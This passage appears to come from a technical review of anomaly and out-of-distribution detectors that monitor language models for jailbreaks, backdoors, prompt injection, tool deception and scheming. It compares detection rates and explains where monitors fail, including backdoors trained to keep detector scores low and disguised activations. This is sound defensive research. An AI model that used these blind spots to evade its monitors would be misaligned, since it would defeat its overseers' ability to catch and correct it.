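The published averages, 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar kinds of harm. Excluding those harms lowers every average by six to eight points, but the gain from using both OOD scores together is slightly larger, at about eight points. Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Tool deception and insecure code stayed almost undetected. The guard model flagged 0.6% of the missing-tool conversations and none of the insecure code, and it flagged safe conversations more often than either.

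The gain from adding the Mahalanobis distance also depends on the threshold. Average recall rises from 33.7% to 34.9% when the monitor may flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, and from 44.1% to 56.3% when it may flag 2%. These figures are approximate, because the same set of results lists 43.1% at the 1% threshold instead of 44.8%.

Feng and colleagues emphasize that a small monitor with OOD detection can match a guard model 20 times its size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The claim doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest monitor with both scores reached 34.8% and the largest guard model alone reached 40.4%.

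More varied training data helped more than OOD detection did. For each failure, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the other six failures. Recall on the omitted failure averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD scores. Some of this gain comes from similarity between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. Recall on insecure code, which is not closely related to any of the other six failures, rose only to 1.9%.

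### Collapsed distinctions

To find out why the Mahalanobis distance misses so much, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a Qwen2.5-32B guard model along their main directions of variation. The in-distribution conversations lay mostly on one line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell near the same line, while tool deception and insecure code lay far from it. The Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains on the test sets far from the line.

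Feng and colleagues suggest that the network collapses distinctions that were irrelevant in training, which makes many test conversations resemble the training data. The same feature collapse affects image classifiers. In the training data, tool calls always succeed, so a guard model can fit this data without representing whether the assistant reported the result honestly.

Collapse explains sycophancy better than it explains tool deception. The tool conversations look different in the plot, yet on this network the Mahalanobis distance raised recall only from 0.6% to 3.6% for missing tools and from 0% to 0.4% for hidden tool use. One possible reason is that the distance gives little weight to directions in which ID data vary a lot, and a plot of the main directions may show those same directions. Another is that a confident "safe" from the guard model can cancel a moderately high distance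 when the monitor adds the two scores.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms, the benchmark includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The Gemma 2 9B guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. The conversations did differ from the reference data used to compute the distance, but the difference was unrelated to safety.

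Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. The formula for the distance shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose Swahili text lies a distance δ from the mean in a direction where the n reference conversations have variance σ². Adding m Swahili conversations raises that variance to about σ² + (m/n)δ², so the direction contributes roughly

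δ² / (σ² + (m/n)δ²) < n/m

to the squared distance of the next Swahili conversation. With 20 examples among 20,000, the contribution stays below 1,000 however large δ is. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a contribution of that size no longer stands out.

However, the added variance also applies to harmful Swahili conversations, and the benchmark has none, so it is unknown whether the fix makes them harder to detect. The fix also requires someone to notice a harmless kind of input and collect examples of it. Twenty examples may be enough for a uniform change such as a new language, but more varied novelty could need many more.

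### Averages that hide a few unusual tokens

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few very surprising ones have little effect. Suppose a model gives most tokens in a 200-token conversation a probability of 0.5. If five tokens have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises from 2 to 2.3. If 60 tokens have a probability of 0.1 instead, it rises to 3.2, although none of them is nearly as surprising. Feng and colleagues saw this difference in real conversations, where flattering language raised the perplexity of many tokens in sycophantic responses, while deception about tools affected very few.

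Averaging activations causes a similar problem. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each OOD text has one token near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell ID texts from OOD texts.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several direction vectors w, and for each of them it gives token vector zₛ the weight

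aₛ = exp(β w·zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β w·zₜ)

where β controls how strongly the weights favor tokens that point along w. AP-OOD forms the weighted average z̄ = Σₛ aₛzₛ for the new text and does the same over all the training tokens to get a reference vector μ. The distance adds up the squared differences over the learned directions:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ⱼ − wⱼ·μⱼ)²

Training makes this distance small on ID texts, with an extra term that stops the vectors w from shrinking to zero. If β is 0, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many directions as entries in each token vector, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

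In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and w·z̄ is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so they get equal weights and w·z̄ is 0. The reference value is also about 1.93, so the squared distance is near 0 for the ID text and about 3.7 for the OOD text.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarize BBC news and on an English–French translation model. The OOD texts for summarization included articles from other news publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The table gives the average FPR95 for detectors that use either the input tokens or the generated output tokens.

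| Detector | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 63.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.4% |

The largest gain was on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the OOD texts most like the training data, where FPR95 fell from 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance to 12.9%. Translation remained difficult for every method. Perplexity did relatively better there, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to a sentence having few correct translations, so that a model's uncertainty probably means the input is unfamiliar. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain which to produce even when the input is familiar.

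These were small models trained for one task. In a chatbot's guard model, it may be enough to use the last token alone instead of averaging over all of them. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's can reflect the whole conversation. The guard model also bases its verdict on that token. With Gemma 2 9B, a Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's last-token activations averaged 44.8% recall, compared with 39.3% when Feng and colleagues averaged the tokens. The last token had no such advantage when they took the activations from the pretrained model instead.

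### Using every layer

Most density-based detectors read one layer, but different attacks may affect different layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how much the last prompt token's activation changes from each layer to the next:

1. Compute the change at every layer, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.
2. Compare each entry of δₗ with its mean and standard deviation over 200 clean examples, and combine the results into one distance per layer.
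3. Put the layers on a common scale and compute a Mahalanobis distance over the whole profile of layer scores. This step catches unusual combinations of layers even when no single layer stands out.
4. Flag the prompt before the model writes anything if the result exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean prompts.

The main test used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. Min and colleagues compared the full method with a version that uses only the third-to-last layer. The table gives averages over 14 backdoors per model.

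| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | Clean prompts flagged, one layer | Clean prompts flagged, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers made a large difference only on Qwen2.5 7B, where many of the backdoors had their strongest effect in the middle of the network. The main advantage of using all layers is that users don't need to know the right layer in advance. It also made evasion harder. When an attacker trained a backdoor to keep the all-layer score low, the single-layer detector missed 35% to 98.5% of triggered prompts across three attacks at a moderate setting, while the all-layer detector missed 0% to 15.5%. At a stronger setting, the all-layer detector missed 76.5%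 of triggered prompts from one of the attacks.

The same score caught every prompt injection that hid plain-text instructions in an email or a programming question. On Llama 3, it caught only 43% of the injections that put code in programming questions. The clean reference examples have to come from the same kind of use, since a general set of instructions did not work for email or code. The score also flagged 12% to 22% of clean prompts, far more than the 1% that MOOD allows, so the detection rates are not comparable.

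### Local sparsity

Density estimates become unreliable in spaces with thousands of dimensions. To address this, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) proposes that similar texts activate only a small, shared set of the latents in a sparse autoencoder. A detector could then compare a new text with its neighbors on those latents alone.

The simpler detector clusters safe texts by their latents and keeps the latents that are active most often across all clusters. It scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster center, measured on the kept latents. A more elaborate version learns a separate selection for each cluster and adjusts the SAE to fit. The unsafe texts were harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table gives AUROC for the five larger models, with a linear classifier trained on labeled unsafe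 texts for comparison.

| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian mixture | 88.1% | 90.6% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Most frequent latents | 91.4% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| Learned selection | 89.6% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
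| Classifier trained on unsafe texts | 99.3% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

The local methods did slightly better on average, but the Gaussian mixture was best on two of the five models. The simple detector's average AUROC fell from 90.4% to 79.0% when it kept the most frequent latents of each cluster separately. This also counts against the proposed explanation, because keeping them separately follows the idea of local sparsity more closely. Chen, Kur and colleagues did show that the latents within a cluster vary in few directions (a median of about 20 on three of the models), but low dimension alone evidently isn't enough for a good detector.

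Unfamiliar but harmless text caused the same problem as Swahili did in MOOD. When the safe test data included two kinds of text absent from the reference set, the simple detector's AUROC ranged from 26.5% to 75.0% across six models. On three of them it was below 50%, so unsafe texts usually looked more normal than safe ones. Adjusting the scores in each cluster with 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless texts raised AUROC to between 96.2% and 98.6%. This takes few labels, but it gives the detector examples of both the unsafe and the unfamiliar harmless texts it will be tested on, so the test no longer measures how it handles unforeseen inputs.

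### Changing the prompt

Perturbation-based detectors for language models mostly target attacks rather than unusual inputs in general. Many jailbreaks depend on an exact sequence of words or characters, so a small change can break them. SmoothLLM, which the survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) describes, changes characters at random in several copies of a prompt, checks whether each response complies, and takes a majority vote.

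*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks by measuring how much a model's responses to altered copies of an input differ in meaning. It makes the copies by applying a combination of 18 kinds of alteration to text or images. If some copies of a jailbreak produce a refusal and others a harmful answer, the responses differ widely, while a harmless question should get similar answers each time. The choice of alterations strongly affects which attacks the detector catches. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the model must generate a response to every copy.

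*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a newer test that checks whether an attack also works on other requests, whereas JailGuard breaks up the attack and looks for a change in behavior. The test keeps the wording around a request and replaces the request with each of ten harmful ones that the model normally refuses. If the responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the detector flags the wording as a jailbreak. This test would miss a jailbreak written for one particular request.

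### Using gradients

*JailbreakZoo* also describes Gradient Cuff, which measures fragility without rewriting the prompt. It makes small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and estimates the gradient, or how quickly the model's rate of accepting the request changes. This gradient tends to be larger for jailbreaks than for normal prompts. ROSS relies on a similar difference in images, which held on CIFAR-10 but reversed on larger problems.

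*GradSafe* (2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, which shows how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For unsafe prompts, these gradients follow a similar pattern in certain parts of the network, which GradSafe locates using a few safe and unsafe examples. It then compares a new prompt's gradient with the unsafe pattern. Unlike GradNorm, it measures similarity to known kinds of harm, so it could miss a new kind with a different pattern.

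### Direct comparisons with density-based detectors

The clearest comparison on harmful prompts is between Min and colleagues' layerwise fingerprints and *LLMScan* (2024), a perturbation-based detector. LLMScan skips each of the model's layers in turn, replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time, and records how the model's output and attention change. A small classifier learns to recognize misbehavior from these changes. In LLMScan's own tests, skipping layers worked better than replacing tokens on 39 of 52 benchmarks.

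Min and colleagues ran both detectors on the same prompts. GCG attacks add an optimized string of gibberish, DAN prompts tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI, and plain requests are harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows AUROC for the models with the largest and smallest gaps between the two detectors.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B, fingerprints | Llama 3 8B, LLMScan | Qwen2.5 14B, fingerprints | Qwen2.5 14B, LLMScan |
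|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86.4% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| DAN | 92.7% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Role-play | 89.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 98.1% |

LLMScan was better throughout, but this doesn't show that perturbation gives a better signal. LLMScan trains a separate classifier for each model and attack using labeled examples of that attack, while the fingerprints use only clean prompts. Labels help even without perturbation: when Min and colleagues trained a classifier on the fingerprints, using other backdoors as examples, it missed 5.6% of backdoor attacks on Llama 3, down from 9.4%. LLMScan also needs 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt, taking 5 to 25 seconds, while the fingerprints come from the run the model makes anyway. A fair test would train the same type of classifier on each kind of signal. The comparison also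 leaves out JailGuard, Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, so it is still unclear how they would compare with a density-based detector on the same prompts.

Another comparison keeps the detector fixed and changes its input. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. The detector has to recognize the Bob behavior from examples of Alice's alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary activations with attributions, which estimate how much parts of the network contribute to the output. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 72.6% with a Mistral model's activations at the best layer and 90.8% with attributions combined over all layers.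 On a model from Meta, the corresponding scores were 53.1% and 53.6%, both close to chance.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks whether trusted examples can account for a model's behavior on a new input. It uses influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how strongly particular examples affect a model's output. For language models, its AUROC was at least 98% on every type of backdoor, including cases where attackers had disguised the activations and activation-based detectors failed. The method works because anomalous inputs have gradients concentrated in directions where changing the weights barely affects normal behavior. An attacker can make the activations look ordinary while the backdoor still depends on those weights.
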